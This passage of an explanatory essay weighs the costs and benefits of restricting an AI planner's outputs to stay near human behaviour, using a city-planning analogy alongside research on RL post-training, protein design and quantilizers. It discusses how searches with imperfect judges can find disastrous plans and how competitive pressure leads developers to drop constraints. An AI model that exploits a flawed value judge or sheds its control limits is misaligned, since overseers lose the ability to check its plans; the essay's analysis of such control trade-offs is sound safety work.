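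The word "sharpening", which has caused some confusion in this debate, means in its narrow sense making a model's already likely answers more likely, with no information about which are correct. Mittal and colleagues compared models trained this way with models rewarded for correct answers. On one test, a 3-billion-parameter model ended at 19.6% with sharpening and 66.9% with rewards for correct answers. Most of that gap came from a late collapse, since the best sharpened version had reached 63.5%. On harder problems with a stronger model, rewarding correct answers was consistently better. These rewards therefore do more than increase confidence, even if they mostly bring out answers the model could already produce.

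Training may add more when a task takes several dependent steps. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer questions by searching a small collection of texts. Some questions required it to use the result of one search to choose the next. Given 64 attempts at each question, with up to five rounds of searching, the original agent solved 77 of 100 such questions and the trained one solved 81.

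That gain is weak evidence because it consists of five questions gained and one lost. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Some of the gained questions may also not reflect a new ability, since an agent that answers a question correctly 1% of the time still fails all 64 attempts about half the time. The comparison with imitation is stronger evidence. An agent trained to copy expert solutions to the same training questions solved only 73. Of the ten questions that only one of the two agents solved, the agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine.

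Other experiments suggest that models can learn to combine skills in new ways with the right practice. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models that practiced single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, didn't learn to carry out long sequences of them, but models that practiced sequences improved, even on problems longer than those in training. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) adds that reinforcement learning produces such combinations only if the model already has the component skills. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora trained models to combine given numbers into an expression with a target value. The models then solved larger problems and used structures absent from their training.

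A teacher can also give a model abilities it originally lacked. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning solved more problems than its original version, no matter how many attempts each was allowed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that small amounts of guidance on problems just beyond a model's ability can have a similar effect.

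If these findings apply to the city, its planner already occasionally writes many of the good plans the city misses, and a moderately loose cap with a good test would recover them. New combinations of familiar measures are harder to reach and can be dangerous, like the one that cut off the hospital.

### New proteins in the laboratory

Protein designers face the same choice between safe repetition and risky extrapolation. They train a model on measured proteins, search for a new sequence with a high predicted score, then make that protein. In *Is Novelty Predictable?* (2023), Clara Fannjiang and Jennifer Listgarten point out that designers have to extrapolate to find anything new, but are likely to get useless proteins if they trust the model too far from its data.

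Some extrapolations succeed on a large scale. In *Deep diversification of an AAV capsid protein by machine learning*, Bryant, Bashir and colleagues (2021) redesigned part of the shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. They made 201,426 variants, of which 110,689 could still package DNA. More than 57,000 of these exceeded the average diversity of the virus's natural types in the redesigned segment. A rule that limited variants to that average would have excluded all of them.

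In *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape* (2024), Freschlin, Fahlberg and colleagues trained several kinds of neural network on the same measurements of a small protein that binds to antibodies, then tested thousands of the networks' designs. Simple networks produced good proteins close to the data, while more elaborate ones produced proteins much further away that still folded but no longer worked. A planner might likewise write a proposal that is coherent and well formatted but would do residents no good. Combining several of the elaborate networks gave reliable designs, but only near the data, so it reduced the risk without extending the safe range.

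### Why moral value is harder to test

Making a useless protein in the laboratory wastes little more than materials and time. Suppose testing one design subtracts 0.01 points and finding a good one adds 100. Testing is then worthwhile if more than one design in 10,000 is good. Researchers can test thousands of designs at once, they know what they are measuring before they start, and another laboratory can repeat the measurement. Checking mathematics answers against an answer key takes even fewer resources.

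The city has none of these advantages when it tests whether a plan is good for people. The panel has to study each proposal, a failed trial harms residents, and residents may disagree about what counts as success. Slow effects and shifting values cause the same trouble here as in the step-by-step cycle. In the second table, these difficulties correspond to a test that passes bad plans, does harm or takes too long, and each narrows the range in which testing is worthwhile.

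Cheap tests also cover less than they seem to. A virus shell that packages DNA may still be useless or dangerous in a patient, so new medicines go through years of trials after passing laboratory tests. Success with machine-designed proteins therefore shows how much a search can find when failures have minor consequences, but it doesn't show how far to trust a value judge.

The city can still separate out the parts of a plan that are easy to test. Engineers can simulate whether minibuses would arrive on time and accountants can check the budget, which leaves the panel to judge whether residents would be better off. Staff can then allow more novelty in a plan's engineering than in how it treats people.

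### Can novelty wait?

Defenders of restriction argue that the city can adopt a good plan later but can't reverse every disaster. Suppose life in the city is worth 100 points a year for the next 200 years, and a breakthrough would add 10 points a year. Testing it for ten years first would lose 100 points. A disaster that permanently halved the value of life there would lose 10,000. The tests are worth the delay if they reduce the chance of that disaster by more than one percentage point.

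This argument is convincing if the delay does no lasting harm and staff use the time to learn something. But suppose the new plan would fix a road junction where five people die every year. Fifty people would die during ten years of testing, and those deaths can't be reversed either. And if staff impose a limit and never run the tests, they give up the benefit instead of postponing it.

Familiar plans also carry risks. A city that has always built houses beside its river may face more danger as floods become more frequent. The judge was tested on results from a drier period, so even plans that once passed may now be outside the validated region. In the second table, lowering the familiar plan's value to −200 reduced the threshold for acting from 91% to 73%. People who wrongly assume that the familiar plan is safe will therefore be too cautious about new ones.

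### Does most value lie in rare plans?

The value lost to a limit depends heavily on how the value of plans is distributed. If the value of drafts follows a bell curve and the judge is perfect, a quantilizer that samples from the best 0.1% of the reference policy's drafts chooses a plan about 3.4 standard deviations above average. Loosening the cap a thousandfold, to the best one in a million, raises this only to about 5.

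If value is heavy-tailed, so that the chance of a draft being worth more than v points is 1/v² for every v above 1, the best 0.1% of drafts are worth an average of 63 points and the best one in a million average 2,000. The same loosening of the cap therefore multiplies the gain by about 32. Someone who thinks a few inventions and institutions account for most human progress will expect a strict cap to sacrifice a lot of value. But the harm from disasters may be just as heavy-tailed, and a search with an imperfect judge can also find plans that lead to them.

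Cohen and colleagues concede that keeping an AI close to human behavior could limit the potential of superhuman intelligence. They offer a route to what they call "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance", not to the best possible performance. That could still be very useful, because a restricted system might consistently produce plans as good as the best one in 1,000 from a whole profession, which no human planner does. But it would not produce a plan that no member of the profession would ever propose.

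They also acknowledge that their proposed system's requests for help may be a significant drawback. An imitator that asks staff for help with 12% of its decisions would ask six questions a year if it wrote 50 proposals a year, but 1,200 a day if it made 10,000 decisions a day. At that rate, staff would soon stop giving careful answers.

### Competition with unrestricted systems

A restricted system may also fall behind unrestricted ones. Suppose a cautious city's economy grows by 3% a year, while rivals with unrestricted planners grow by 5% but have a 3% chance of ruin each year. After 35 years, a surviving rival's economy would have doubled relative to the cautious city's. Only about a third of the rivals would survive, so a typical city would have been better off with the restriction. But the survivors would be the richest cities, and they might attract the cautious city's businesses or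 lead its voters to think the limits were a mistake.

Developers already face mild pressure to remove this kind of constraint. Some, for example, dropped the KL penalty from reasoning training. A developer using a value judge would have the same incentive but no known correct answers to check the results against.

Restricting one city's planner also does little good if a rival city's disaster spreads. If an unrestricted planner in the next city poisons a shared river, the cautious city suffers the damage without any of the gains. It then has good reason to seek an agreement that every city on the river will limit its planner. Such an agreement would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of restriction, provided each city could check that the others complied.
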